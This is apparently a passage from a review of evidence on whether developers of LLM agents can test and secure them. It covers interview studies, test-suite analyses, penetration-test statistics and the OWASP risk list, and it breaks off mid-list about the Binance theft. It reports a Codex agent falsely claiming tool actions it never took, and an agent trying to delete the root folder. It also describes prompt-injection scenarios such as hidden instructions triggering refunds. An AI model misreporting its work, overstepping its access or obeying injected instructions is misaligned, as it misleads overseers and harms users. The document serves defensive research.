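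The ten developers who struggled to assess risks often ran into the oracle problem. One, who worked on a legal and compliance agent, saw "almost no way to say" whether an output was correct. Metamorphic testing would have given this developer something to check. For instance, changing the names of the parties to a contract should not normally change whether it complies with the law, so the agent's answer should stay the same. Another developer couldn't get enough test examples specific to a client's business from the client, a problem that a course in testing would not have solved.

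Thirteen participants found no mature controls. One said developers "desperately need" better ways to steer an agent, and participants described the problem as an open area of research. They are right, because nobody has found a way to make a model reliably separate instructions from data. An engineer who admits to not knowing how to do this may be better informed than one who claims to have done it.

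A developer who says they don't know how to secure an agent may not have learned something that testers already know, may lack the data to apply it, or may face a problem that nobody knows how to solve. Only the first case fits the complaint that engineers lack the skills. The interviews include all three cases, but the counts don't separate them.

Some of the confidence developers express in the interviews is also hard to judge. One developer worried less about an agent inventing function calls because larger models "don't hallucinate anymore" and because the team had adopted a well-known method for combining reasoning with tool use. The claim about hallucination may well be true of the models this team uses, but an interviewer can't tell whether the developer bases it on thousands of test runs or on a few weeks without a visible failure.

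Lee and colleagues recruited only people who had already worked on the risks of their agents, and they acknowledge that such people are probably more aware of risk than most. IBM also had an AI ethics board and its own governance tools, so the average builder elsewhere has probably thought less about these risks. But developers at a company as large as IBM can leave some of the work to specialists. IBM's cybersecurity team, for example, flagged one of the agents for trying to find and delete the root folder, the top-level directory of a computer's files. A start-up with five engineers has no such team, so at least one of them has to know more about attacks than many IBM developers need to.

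Other interview studies are smaller or concern different people. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) draws on interviews with five practitioners, whose products included banking chatbots and software that summarises calls to a call center. They build AI products, but they were asked how they find and fix failures in daily work, and five people are too few to represent a profession. *Organization Matters* (2025) draws on interviews with 17 people working in or close to red teaming in China. Some attacked models for technology companies or outside testing firms, while others were product managers or university researchers.

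People who do this work in industry are hard to recruit for interviews. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) invited 16 industry practitioners, and three took part. Of its 22 interviewees, 15 were PhD students. A company has little to gain from letting its staff describe how they attack its products, and those who refuse may be unusually skilled, unusually embarrassed or busy. The published interviews may therefore miss both the best and the worst practice.

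### Studies from before the chatbots

Researchers were asking similar questions when most AI products were classifiers, such as programs that label images or detect fraud. Kumar and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), and 25 of the organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Boenisch and colleagues surveyed machine-learning practitioners for *"I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems"* (2021) and found relatively low awareness of security and privacy.

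In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023), Grosse and colleagues asked 139 practitioners about attacks on their systems and how much these concerned them. For *"Security is Not My Field, I'm a Stats Guy"* (2023), Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers to find out why companies had so few defences, which people usually attribute to a lack of knowledge. A lack of educational resources was one reason, but so were weak motivation within the company, difficulty in assessing the risk, and goals that favoured other work.

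These studies make it unlikely that the gap began with language models. They can't show how large it is now, because the attacks and the people building AI products have both changed. Attacks then typically altered an image slightly so that a classifier mislabelled it, or corrupted a company's training data. Respondents had usually trained models themselves. Many of today's builders are software engineers who rent a model and have never trained one, and they face attacks that anyone can write in ordinary language. Knowing how to defend an image classifier would not teach an engineer to look for an attacker's instructions in a product description.

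### People who do not know what they are missing

Surveys that ask people about their own skills can make less informed engineers look more skilled, and a better sample wouldn't solve this. For example, an engineer might think prompt injection is much like SQL injection, a misconception that David C meets among security professionals, and so believe that a good filter is the standard fix. Asked whether the team can test an AI product, this engineer would say yes. A colleague who has read how attackers who adapt beat published defences may say no. If builders learned more about prompt injection, the share reporting a skills gap might even rise for a while.

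Answers about practice are just as hard to interpret. Cobalt, which sells penetration tests, reports that 66% of its survey respondents said they regularly test their generative AI products. For the online shop, that could mean checking every month that the assistant replies politely and gets the order number right, or hiring a red team twice a year to try to steal refunds. The shop would count toward the 66% either way, but it would learn nothing about attacks from the monthly checks.

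None of these surveys and interviews measured how many builders could find a known weakness in a product. Direct tests of this kind are hard to find in the literature. *Aware but Unprepared* (2025) comes close, comparing 61 students' awareness of security with their behaviour when using code written by a language model. Of these students, 51 had completed an undergraduate security course. But checking code from a model is a different skill from testing a product that contains one, and students in a security class aren't working builders.

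Researchers could test what engineers know by giving them the shop's assistant for a day with two weaknesses planted in it. One is a product description containing hidden instructions that trigger a refund, and the other is a refund function that accepts a negative amount. An engineer who finds only the negative amount can test ordinary software but lacks the newer skill of testing for hidden instructions. One who misses both may be a weak tester in general, or may have needed more time. The researchers could then add a filter on incoming mail and ask the engineers whether it fixes the problem with the product description. It doesn't, because the description never passes through that filter.

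The sample could be far smaller than ISC2's. If 30 out of 100 randomly chosen builders found the hidden instructions, the true share would probably lie between 21% and 40%, which would directly support the claim that most builders miss such an attack. Random selection would be the hard part, because employers would have to release engineers who had shown no interest in security. Volunteers would be easier to get but would probably do better than other builders.

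## What tests do development teams write?

Much agent software is open source, so researchers can read a team's tests without recruiting volunteers. If the online shop published the code of its support assistant, anyone could check whether a test sends a negative amount to the refund function or hides instructions in a product description. Published tests are better evidence of what teams do than survey answers, but weaker evidence of what they know, because a team may leave out a test it knows how to write.

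### Many ordinary tests, few attacks

GitHub, where most open-source projects publish their code, lets users mark projects they like with a star. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, selected 157 agent projects with at least 100 stars in May 2026. In each one, a model could take some kind of action, such as running a command or editing a file. Nearly half were tools for programming. Reviewers searched the documentation, code and settings for four kinds of test:

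| Kind of test | Projects | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional tests | 137 | 87.3% | OpenHands tests how it stores users' secrets |
| Security or safety tests | 95 | 60.5% | Browser Use tests that its agent cannot open a blocked website |
| Evaluations, benchmarks and red-team-like tests | 78 | 49.7% | Gemini CLI tests whether its agent chooses the expected tools |
| Prompt-injection, jailbreak and other adversarial tests | 8 | 5.1% | Hermes Agent tests injection against its scheduled tools |

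A project can appear in several rows, and one test is enough to include it in a row. The eight projects in the last row therefore include any that tried a few attacks once. In one of them, oh-my-claudecode, tests check that the harness always puts a fixed system message before file contents and the user's text, and that it rejects file names containing line breaks and similar tricks. These precautions are sensible, but an attacker can put instructions in a file with a normal name, and none of these tests would show how the model responds to those instructions.

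The last row also leaves out useful work. Browser Use isn't in it, but its tests check that the agent cannot reach private network addresses and that the software strips password fields from its snapshots of web pages. These limits would still apply if an attacker fooled the model. The shop's test that every refund above $100 waits for approval would also count as a security test rather than an adversarial one, though it might prevent more theft than testing with a long list of malicious emails.

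Far more teams had built limits than had tested them with attacks. Of the 148 projects that let a model run commands on the host computer, 137 had some form of approval or authorisation, and 103 had a sandbox, which keeps the agent's commands away from the rest of the computer. Dai and colleagues mainly criticise how unevenly teams apply these controls. A command that needs approval in a chat session may run unchecked when the same agent works in an automatic mode. The shop would make this mistake if it capped refunds but let the assistant issue store credit with no cap. Dai and colleagues recommend attaching each control to the thing it protects, rather than to one way of reaching it, and writing a test that fails if someone removes the control.

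The reviewers also recorded 45 projects in which outside text could influence a later action. Among projects with this weakness, 97.8% lacked adversarial tests, which would be 44 of the 45. The count of 45 looks low, because browser sessions were a concern in 119 projects and any web page an agent reads can contain an attacker's instructions.

These counts are uncertain because the reviewers revised their categories as they went and didn't measure how often two of them agreed about the same project. They also used a language model to help find relevant files and checked the results by hand, which catches wrongly flagged files more easily than missed ones. But even if they missed as many projects with adversarial tests as they found, the share would still be only about 10%. The counts record whether a test exists, not whether it works. The sample consists of popular public projects and overrepresents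 coding and browser agents.

### Tests concentrate on the predictable parts

In *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) classified individual tests rather than counting projects, which gives a team with one test the same weight as a team with a thousand. They collected about 127,000 tests from 39 frameworks, which are reusable code for building agents, and 439 applications built with such frameworks, all written in Python. They then took random samples of 377 framework tests and 382 application tests and determined by hand what each one tested.

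About 30% of the framework tests and 39% of the application tests covered tools and supporting code such as databases and parsers. In each sample, about 5% of tests covered the model and its planning, and around 1%, or roughly four tests, covered prompts. In older machine-learning projects, where teams usually trained their own models, 24–30% of the testing effort went to the model.

Hasan and colleagues say in their summary that over 70% of the testing effort goes into predictable components such as tools and workflows. In their detailed results, the share exceeds 70% only for applications, and only if outputs, logs and operational limits (such as timeouts, guardrails and authentication) are also counted. With these included, the share was 76% of application tests and 65% of framework tests.

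Much of this allocation is reasonable, because the shop can repair its refund function but not a model it rents. Neglecting prompts is harder to defend, because the builder writes them and a change of model can break them. Hasan and colleagues imagine a smart-home assistant that turns on the lights when someone says "It's too dark to read". After the provider updates the model, the assistant sometimes asks whether the user would like the lights on instead. Nothing crashes, and every test of the lighting code still passes. To catch the change, a test has to send the sentence to the real model and check whether the lights come on.

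The 1% figure is a share of test functions, not of teams. Hasan and colleagues counted functions whose names begin with "test_" in files whose names begin the same way, which leaves out many evaluations. For example, Alibaba's DeepResearch, one of the projects in Dai and colleagues' sample, keeps its evaluation questions in data files and runs them with separate scripts. Such omissions probably explain much of the difference between the 1% of tests that target prompts and the half of projects in which Dai and colleagues found evaluations or similar tests. A function that sends 500 different emails through an assistant also counts as only one test.

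The samples represent large projects better than typical ones. Ten applications contained about 70% of all the application tests, and the researchers kept these proportions in their sample. That left roughly 115 tests from the other 429 applications, so most of those applications had no tests in the sample. The percentages also depend on uncertain labels. In a trial on 15% of the sample, two researchers labelled what each test was checking. Their agreement scored 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A third researcher helped settle the disagreements, and one researcher then labelled the rest alone.

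Hasan and colleagues' percentages cover only 439 applications whose teams had already decided to test. The researchers found 1,144 applications that met their other requirements, including at least two contributors and regular updates, but dropped 705 that had fewer than two test files with the usual kind of name. Some of the 705 probably name their test files differently, but others may have no tests at all. The share of projects with conventional tests in Dai and colleagues' sample, 87.3%, may also be unusually high, because those projects were popular enough to attract users who complain about bugs.

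Teams that do test seem to have adapted to unpredictable output. More than a quarter of the sampled tests run the same check on many inputs, compared with 9% in an earlier study of ordinary software. Tests of how the software handles errors are about three times as common as in ordinary software. These comparisons are rough because the earlier figures come from other researchers, who sampled different kinds of code. Teams behind the ten most popular frameworks used nearly the same testing methods as the rest.

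### How much of the code do the tests reach?

Testers measure coverage in lines or in branches, the alternative paths that code can take. Suppose the shop's refund code has four lines:

1. Read the refund amount from the model's output.
2. Check whether it is over $100.
3. If it is, hold the refund for approval.
4. Otherwise, pay it.

A test with a $40 refund executes lines 1, 2 and 4, so line coverage is 75%. It follows one of the two branches, so branch coverage is 50%. Adding a test with a $150 refund brings both figures to 100%.

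Tests with full coverage can still be weak. If the $150 test checks only that the code finishes without an error, it will pass even if the money goes out immediately. Mutation testing checks for weak tests by planting small faults in the code, one at a time, and rerunning the tests. For example, a mutation tool might change "over $100" to "$100 or more". The $40 and $150 tests would still pass, but a test with exactly $100 would fail. The mutation score is the share of planted faults that make at least one test fail.

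In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured coverage and mutation scores for ten widely used agents, each with at least 10,000 stars. They concentrated on harness code that depends on what the model returns, which includes all four lines above but not the code that fetches the shop's mail. To find this code, they wrote a program that follows the model's output through the rest of the software. The code they found made up 22% of the lines on average but 32% of the branches, because much of it decides what to do next.

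| Agent | Main use | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | Programming | 93% | 83% | 71% |
| Roo Code | Programming | 68% | 62% | 61% |
| OpenClaw | General-purpose | 57% | 51% | 53% |
| OpenHands | Fixing reported software problems | 55% | 53% | 42% |
| Aider | Programming | 54% | 49% | 35% |
| SWE-agent | Fixing reported software problems | 45% | 44% | 24% |
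| Browser Use | Web browsing | 28% | 25% | 25% |
| PR-Agent | Reviewing code | 27% | 26% | 17% |
| GPT Researcher | Writing research reports | 11% | 11% | 4% |
| RD-Agent | Data-driven research | 5% | 7% | 4% |
| Average | | 44% | 41% | 34% |

About 38% of the planted faults were in code that no test executed. Another 26% were in code that tests executed, but no test failed. The tests therefore caught a little over half of the faults in the code they executed, and a team that raised its coverage without improving its checks would still miss many.

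These teams don't seem to avoid testing model-dependent code in particular. Average line coverage for the whole projects was slightly higher, at 49%, and average branch coverage was lower, at 37%. The number of tests doesn't explain the differences in coverage between projects well either. Aider and PR-Agent each have about 20,000 lines of code and between 470 and 490 tests, but Aider's tests cover twice as much of the model-dependent code.

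To find out why Kimi Code did so well, Xiong and colleagues compared its tests with OpenClaw's. Both rely heavily on mocks, as all ten agents do. A mock is a stand-in that returns whatever the tester has written. When a mock replaces the model, a test gives the same result every time and costs nothing in model fees. *Tangent* (2026), an earlier study of tests for agent applications by Rangeet Pan, Tyler Stennett and colleagues, also found heavy use of mocks.

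The two teams organise their mocks differently. Kimi Code's developers built reusable helpers that generate valid fake replies, play out sequences of tool calls and imitate the servers the agent connects to. Developers can combine these helpers to test unusual situations. OpenClaw's developers more often set up each test separately, so to test code deep in the harness they have to recreate all the earlier steps by hand. Xiong and colleagues looked closely at only two agents, so other differences between the teams may matter too. But if the researchers are right, good conventional engineering explains the best-tested agent's result more than any special knowledge of language models does.

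*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* also examines 700 decisions in the model-dependent code. Existing tests tried every outcome for 26% of them, some outcomes for 25%, and none for about half. Rules that allow or block an action were tested most thoroughly, with every outcome tried for 15 of 30. That share was lowest for decisions about coordinating the agent's steps (14 of 98) and nearly as low for decisions about recovering from errors (9 of 51). Testing a rule takes only a simple input, such as a refund of $150, whereas testing error recovery requires recreating what the agent had already done when something went wrong.

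Mocks also make some security tests easy to write, even for developers with no skill in attacking models. The shop could have the mock request a $5,000 refund, as a fooled model might, and check that the harness holds it for approval. But a mock can't show how often a malicious email fools the real model, so Kimi Code's 93% isn't evidence that it resists prompt injection. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends combining mocks with detailed records of each run and automatic checks on those records. Its case studies report faster diagnosis and higher coverage, but it doesn't compare these results with development without these methods.

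The ranking in the table may partly reflect programming languages. The top three agents are the only ones written mainly in TypeScript or JavaScript, and Xiong and colleagues used different tools to plant faults in those languages than in Python. The averages show that popular agents contain a lot of untested code, and HarnessTester, a test generator from the same paper, has already found real bugs in that code. They don't show that people who build agents test less thoroughly than other programmers, because the study didn't measure ordinary software for comparison.

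Some failures are hard to catch even when tests run the right code. In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) read 3,037 bug reports about OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and two agent frameworks. In 255 cases, the failure depended on both a particular model output and how the harness handled it. The largest group was 108 silent errors, in which the agent carried on and produced a wrong result without warning. Another 71 were crashes.

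In one silent error, Codex reported that it had started a program, opened the browser's developer tools and inspected the network traffic. The user had never given it access to those tools, and the harness had no record of the calls. A test that checked only whether the final report looked sensible would have passed. To catch the error, a test would have had to compare the report with the log of tool calls. Silent errors may be even more common than reported, since users can report only what they notice.

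Chen and colleagues also found that users and developers often disagreed about what to fix. Users tended to ask for a guardrail in the harness, while developers sometimes blamed the model. A developer who blames the model for a failure has little reason to add a test for it to the harness, even if a simple check would have prevented the damage.

### What teams with working products do

Open-source projects may differ from products inside companies. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main analysis uses the 86 survey responses about agents in live or pilot use.

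Pan and colleagues report in their summary that 74% of these agents depend primarily on human evaluation. Only 31 people answered the underlying question, and they could choose more than one method. Of these, 23 (74%) chose human evaluation, 16 chose a language model acting as judge, and 13 chose fixed rules. Their answers don't establish which method they relied on most. Even if the 31 were a random sample, the true share using human evaluation could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. The sample wasn't random, because Pan and colleagues found respondents mainly through events and a course connected with the University of California, Berkeley, an industry meetup and their own professional networks.

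"Human evaluation" also covers two activities that provide different evidence. During development, an expert may read and correct a sample of outputs. In the finished product, a person may approve each action before it takes effect, as when an engineer decides whether to carry out a repair that an agent recommends. Like staff approval of refunds at the shop, this limits the damage but provides little evidence about the agent itself.

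Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 (75%) had no formal benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of tasks with expected results. Instead they relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different users and compare the results. An A/B test can show which version of the shop's assistant customers prefer, but it is poorly suited to finding an injection that steals one refund a month, because a single theft hardly changes either version's average.

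The teams had practical reasons for not building benchmarks. In regulated fields such as insurance, they couldn't use public data and had to pay experts to write and label examples, which took some teams months. One team adapted its voice agent so much for each client that a shared benchmark made little sense. Some results also arrive too late for daily testing. A team working on insurance approvals may learn of a mistake only when it causes a financial loss or delays a patient's treatment. Programming agents are easier to test because the team can run the code the agents write.

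Teams gave security less attention than correctness. Those interviewed relied on product design to keep their agents safe, for example by letting an agent read data but not change it. Many also limited who could use the agent, and in the survey, 52% of deployed agents served a company's own employees. But 69% handled confidential data, and read-only access doesn't stop an agent from revealing what it reads. If the shop's assistant could look up orders but not pay refunds, an attacker could no longer steal money by injecting instructions into a delivery note, but might still get another customer's address in a reply.

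Even these teams had more experience than a typical beginner. *Testing the Untestable?* (2025), by Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues, analysed 99 reports by students who had built LLM applications in a university course. The students combined automated tests with manual testing and rewording prompts. Their reports can't represent professional practice, but they point to a weakness of repository studies, which can miss manual testing because trying out prompts may leave no test file.

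### Does a missing test mean missing knowledge?

Hasan and colleagues make the most direct attempt to infer what developers know from the tests they write. They looked for testing methods designed for unpredictable output and rarely found them. DeepEval, a tool that can use a second model to grade the first one's output, appeared in 1.1% of the application tests and none of the framework tests. Setting a model's temperature to zero, which makes its output less random, appeared in less than 1% of each sample. Hasan and colleagues suggest that many developers may not know about these methods.

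Hasan and colleagues also give other explanations, which their data can't separate. A judge has to read the original input as well as the output, which can roughly double the number of tokens a team pays for. They cite a cost of nearly $79 per 1,000 evaluations with a top reasoning model. Judges are also slower than ordinary tests, and they make mistakes. Developers prefer to test what they can control, and many treat variable output as normal model behavior, not a fault. The count may also miss knowledgeable teams, such as one that runs its own judge every night from a separate script.

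Pan and colleagues, by contrast, say teams choose simple methods deliberately and "not from lack of sophistication". They are describing how teams build agents. For instance, 14 of the 20 interviewed teams used models without further training, partly because a specially trained model needs expensive retraining when the provider releases a new version. This doesn't show that teams also chose to do without benchmarks. Several wanted better ways to evaluate their agents but couldn't get the data. A team might also describe a gap in its skills as a design choice when talking to researchers, and the interviews provide no independent way to check.

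Cost can't explain all the missing tests. Any competent programmer could write a test that requests a $5,000 refund using a mock instead of a real model. Yet 62 of Dai and colleagues' 157 projects had no security or safety tests, and RD-Agent's tests reached only 5% of its model-dependent lines. Microsoft, which makes RD-Agent, employs plenty of people who know how to test software. RD-Agent's developers may have seen it as research code, or put new features first.

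So teams often leave out tests they almost certainly know how to write, and they might leave out adversarial tests for the same reasons. The absence of adversarial tests therefore doesn't prove that developers don't know how to write them. Nearly all projects that let a model run commands have approval controls, which suggests that their developers know an agent can do something harmful. But they may not know how an attacker would cause it, because an approval prompt also protects against ordinary mistakes, and a developer could copy one from another project without thinking about prompt injection.

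Private tests weaken the inference further. A company has good reason to keep its attacks out of a public repository, since publishing them would help attackers and the results might reveal weaknesses it hasn't fixed. The sample of 157 projects includes Codex and Gemini CLI, whose makers also train the models behind them and can test those models for injection without adding anything to the agent's repository. For such projects, the true share with adversarial tests could be well above 5.1%. A small open-source project with no security staff is less likely to have a hidden test suite. Private testing isn't necessarily thorough, either. Most of the 20 teams Pan and colleagues interviewed worked on products that outsiders can't inspect, and 15 of the 20 had no fixed set of tasks to run before a release.

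## How do deployed products fare under attack?

In a penetration test, specialists attack a finished product with its owner's permission and report the flaws they find. The results reflect everything the builder did to protect the product, including tests and safeguards that never appear in a public repository. Most respondents to the survey by Cobalt, a testing company, said they regularly test their AI products. Cobalt also publishes figures from its own tests of LLM applications.

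### What penetration testers find

Cobalt (2025) rated 32% of its findings in LLM applications as serious, meaning high or critical risk. Clients had fixed only 21% of these, compared with 69% of serious findings across all of Cobalt's tests. The next edition, *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year* (April 2026), again reports that 32% of findings in LLM applications were serious, compared with 12% overall.

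| Cobalt's tests of LLM applications | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Findings rated serious | 32% | 32% |
| Serious findings that clients had fixed | 21% | 38% |
| Typical time to fix a serious finding | 19 days | 36 days |

The fix rate improved a lot but was still the lowest of any product type Cobalt tests. For APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data, it was 77%. The 2026 announcement gives 52% as the total fix rate and 86% as the share of high-risk findings that a typical organisation fixes, but neither is clearly the same measure as the earlier 69%.

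The 32% is a share of findings, not of products. Suppose testers find 25 flaws in the online shop's ordinary website, three of them serious, and three flaws in its support assistant, one of them serious. The serious share is 12% for the website and 33% for the assistant, although the website has three times as many serious flaws. Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) states that AI applications produce high-risk findings at 2.7 times the rate of conventional software. That ratio is 32% divided by 12%, so it doesn't show that a typical LLM application has 2.7 times as many serious flaws.

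Cobalt's data come from more than 2,700 organisations that chose to have something tested. A company that pays for a penetration test probably takes security more seriously than one that doesn't, so untested products may be worse. But clients may also send in the products that worry them most, and a sample with many risky products will have a high share of serious findings even if their builders are as skilled as anyone else. The same injection is a minor flaw in a chatbot that suggests recipes and a serious one in an assistant that pays refunds. Nobody outside Cobalt can tell which effect is stronger.

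Inexperience could still be the cause, although Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* treats the ratio's holding at 2.7 for two years as proof that it isn't. Companies keep adding AI to their products, and many of the teams tested in 2026 may have been building their first LLM application. The ratio could stay the same even if every team learned quickly, as long as new beginners kept arriving.

The same article breaks the findings down by type. Its severity figures appear to be the share of each type that testers rated serious:

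| Type of flaw | Share of findings | Rated serious |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 37.6% | 34.4% |
| Insecure output handling: the software passes on what the model returns without checking it | 10.2% | 24.4% |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 6.2% | 28% |
| Excessive agency: the model has more tools, permissions or freedom than its job requires | 4% | 37.5% |
| Insecure plugin design and model theft | 0.5% | 50% |

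The percentages are consistent with a total of about 400 findings. If that is the total, 151 were prompt injections, 52 of them serious, and the 50% in the last row is one finding out of two. Even if the findings were a random sample, the overall figure of 32% would have a margin of error of four to five percentage points.

A year earlier, prompt injection made up only 11.5% of findings. The most common flaw then was SQL injection, at nearly 20%, according to Cobalt's *The LLM Security Blind Spot*. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre considers SQL injection rare on modern websites, so its frequency here is surprising. Perhaps companies connect models to old internal systems that strangers could never reach before, or some products let the model write database queries itself. Testers have known how to find SQL injection for decades, and they don't need to know how to attack models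 to do it.

Prompt injection may have risen from 11.5% to 37.6% because Cobalt's testers looked harder for it or because more clients submitted agents instead of simple chatbots. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that products became easier to attack.

### Can the builder fix what the testers find?

Gunter Ollmann, Cobalt's chief technology officer, attributes the low fix rate largely to weaknesses in the models, which clients often can't repair themselves. If he is right, the comparison with other software is partly unfair, because a team that finds a fault in its own code can fix it.

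In Cobalt's 2026 edition, serious prompt injections made up about 13% of all findings and 40% of the serious ones. If clients had fixed none of these and 69% of the other serious findings, the fix rate for all serious findings would have been about 41%, close to the reported 38%. By this rough estimate, flaws in the model could account for most of the gap in 2026.

The same explanation doesn't work for 2025. Prompt injections were at most 36% of that year's serious findings, even if every injection was serious. If clients had fixed none of them and 69% of the rest, they would have fixed about 44% of all serious findings, more than twice the actual 21%. They must have left many other serious flaws open, which their own teams could have fixed unless most of those flaws also depended on the model.

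The way a tester describes a flaw can also determine whether fixing it depends on the model provider. If the tester of the shop's assistant writes "the model obeys instructions hidden in product descriptions", the shop can't close the finding, because no provider sells a model that never does this. If the tester writes "hidden instructions can trigger a refund above $100", the shop can close it the same afternoon by enforcing the limit in the refund function, even though the model is still as easy to fool. A team that understands this will fix more of its findings than one that waits for a better model.

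Cobalt has tested ordinary software for longer than LLM applications, so its clients have had more time to deal with the older findings, which may distort the comparison too. The typical time to fix is also hard to interpret, because it covers only flaws that were fixed and can rise when a team finally clears a difficult backlog. Cobalt explains the increase from 19 to 36 days this way, and the higher fix rate supports that explanation.

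### Flaws in the packages that builders install

Builders get most of the code in their products by installing packages, which are reusable pieces of software that other people maintain. A flaw in one package affects every product that uses it. When someone finds such a flaw, GitHub can publish a security advisory that describes it and lists the affected versions.

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examines whether these flaws are new in kind. The researchers collected 295 advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026 that mention language models or related software. The advisories covered 133 packages, 84 of them clearly built for work with language models. The researchers looked at how each advisory classified the underlying coding mistake, using a standard catalogue of software weaknesses.

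They found no new kind of coding mistake. The most common, appearing 24 times, was code injection, in which a program runs outside text as if it were part of its own code. Unsafe deserialization, in which a program rebuilds stored or transmitted data in a way that lets the data trigger unwanted actions, appeared 22 times. One such flaw was in vLLM, a popular program for running models on a company's own servers. Injection of system commands, malicious scripts in web pages and access to forbidden files were also common. All of these are familiar to anyone who tests web applications.

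One of the advisories covers an ordinary mistake in spacy-llm, a package that adds language models to a text-processing library. The package builds its prompts from templates, which are texts with gaps for the program to fill in. Many template systems also run small pieces of code inside the text, so an attacker who can get text into the template itself may be able to run code of their own. GitHub's entry accurately classifies this as code injection, but Shifat and colleagues object that the label leaves out how the attack reaches the program, which can involve the prompt or text that the model generated.

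The cause was an ordinary security mistake that a competent web tester would know to look for. The tester might still miss it by checking only the text that users type, because output from the product's own model looks like trusted internal data. Few teams that merely install spacy-llm would test the code inside every package, but once the advisory is public, they can find the flaw with a routine check of installed versions, which requires no knowledge of language models.

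To see what the standard catalogue misses, two of the researchers read a random sample of 100 advisories for the relevant packages and sorted them by OWASP's 2025 list of risks. An advisory could fall into several categories, and 37 did. The researchers labelled 44 as supply-chain risks, 20 as excessive agency and 18 as prompt injection. Almost any flaw in a package is a supply-chain risk to the people who install it, so the first figure is less informative than it looks. Prompt injection and excessive agency mostly occurred together with ordinary injection flaws, as when a malicious prompt causes a model to pass a command to code that runs it unchecked.

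Advisories don't measure how many live products are vulnerable. A flawed package may be in thousands of products or none, and some builders will have updated it within a day. Advisories also probably underrepresent minor flaws, because people are less likely to write one up for a public database than for a paying client. About 65% of the 295 advisories were rated high or critical, twice the serious share in Cobalt's tests.

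Scans of live servers could show how many products have ordinary flaws, such as a vulnerable software version or a missing password. They are much less suited to measuring prompt injection. To find out whether another company's support assistant will pay a forbidden refund, a researcher would have to try to get one, and doing that without the company's permission is an attack.

### Why prompt injection ranks first

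OWASP based its earlier lists of risks for LLM applications on expert opinion. For the August 2026 edition, which OWASP (2026) describes as the work of hundreds of AI security experts, it also compared that opinion with recorded cases. It gathered 7,714 reports, of which 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to classify. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the community vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter.

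OWASP calls all 7,714 reports incidents, but many did not involve an attack. RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026), apparently by one of the people behind the list, names the four sources. Three, CVE, GitHub's advisories and OSV, catalogue software flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them. The fourth, AIAAIC, collects cases of harm and controversy involving AI. A flaw can therefore count as much as a theft, even if a researcher reported it before any attacker noticed it.

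The vote was also small for a project of this size. RockCyber estimates that roughly 29 practitioners voted, and their opinions seem to have supplied three quarters of the weight, though hundreds of people may well have written and reviewed the text.

These voters ranked prompt injection first, but it came twelfth in the incident data. A weighted average of the two ranks would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75. Disclosure of sensitive information finished second, and it is the only risk where Invicti reports full agreement between votes and incidents. If it ranked second in both, its average would be 2, and it should have finished ahead of prompt injection. So OWASP must have combined something other than plain ranks, such as scores that reflect how strongly people voted, or used its own judgement at the end. Invicti's account suggests judgement, since it gives OWASP's explanation for the low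 incident count as the main reason prompt injection stayed first.

That explanation, which OWASP calls the "defense effect", is that teams work hard to prevent prompt injection. Invicti goes further and concludes from the low counts that the defences are working. That is hard to believe, because Cobalt's professional testers find more prompt injections than any other flaw in the products they examine. Dai and colleagues also found adversarial tests in only a small number of popular agent projects. The defence effect may be real at a few well-staffed companies, but it probably can't explain most of the low count.

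RockCyber offers a more convincing reason. Databases such as CVE record a specific flaw in a specific version of a product, but prompt injection often isn't tied to a version and has no patch, and the vendor may not agree that anything is broken. The sample of advisories that Shifat and colleagues read by hand supports this. Prompt injection was the third most common label they assigned, but the standard weakness codes on the same advisories would usually not have shown it.

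Successful injections can also go unnoticed. Monitoring software looks for crashes, error messages and repeated attempts, but a model that follows a planted instruction returns a fluent answer and causes none of these. A forbidden refund looks like any other until somebody checks the policy. In Cobalt's survey, 18% of organisations weren't sure whether they had suffered a security incident involving a language model in the past year.

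RockCyber's overall measure of agreement between votes and incidents is 0.20, where 0 is chance level, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.57. The two could therefore be unrelated or agree moderately well. The uncertainty comes mainly from the small number of risk categories, so even thousands of incidents can't settle the question.

The disagreement ran the other way for misinformation, meaning false or misleading output that people or other software then rely on. Voters ranked it near the bottom, but it was near the top in the incident data, and it finished seventh. News reports of embarrassing chatbot answers may have inflated its incident count, since anyone can spot and publicise a wrong answer. Still, security practitioners may underrate failures that need no attacker, such as the airline chatbot misstating the bereavement policy.

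Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, supported by both votes and incidents. In the list's announcement (OWASP, 2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls it the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly. It is also easier to test for than prompt injection, because the tester can find flaws without writing malicious emails. The tester lists every tool the assistant can use and checks which ones it needs. If the shop's assistant can delete customer accounts, for example, that is a flaw.

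### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The company published a preliminary report five days later, and Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises the sequence:

1. In June, an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets, which hold its customers' cryptocurrency, downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what he did and whom he worked with.
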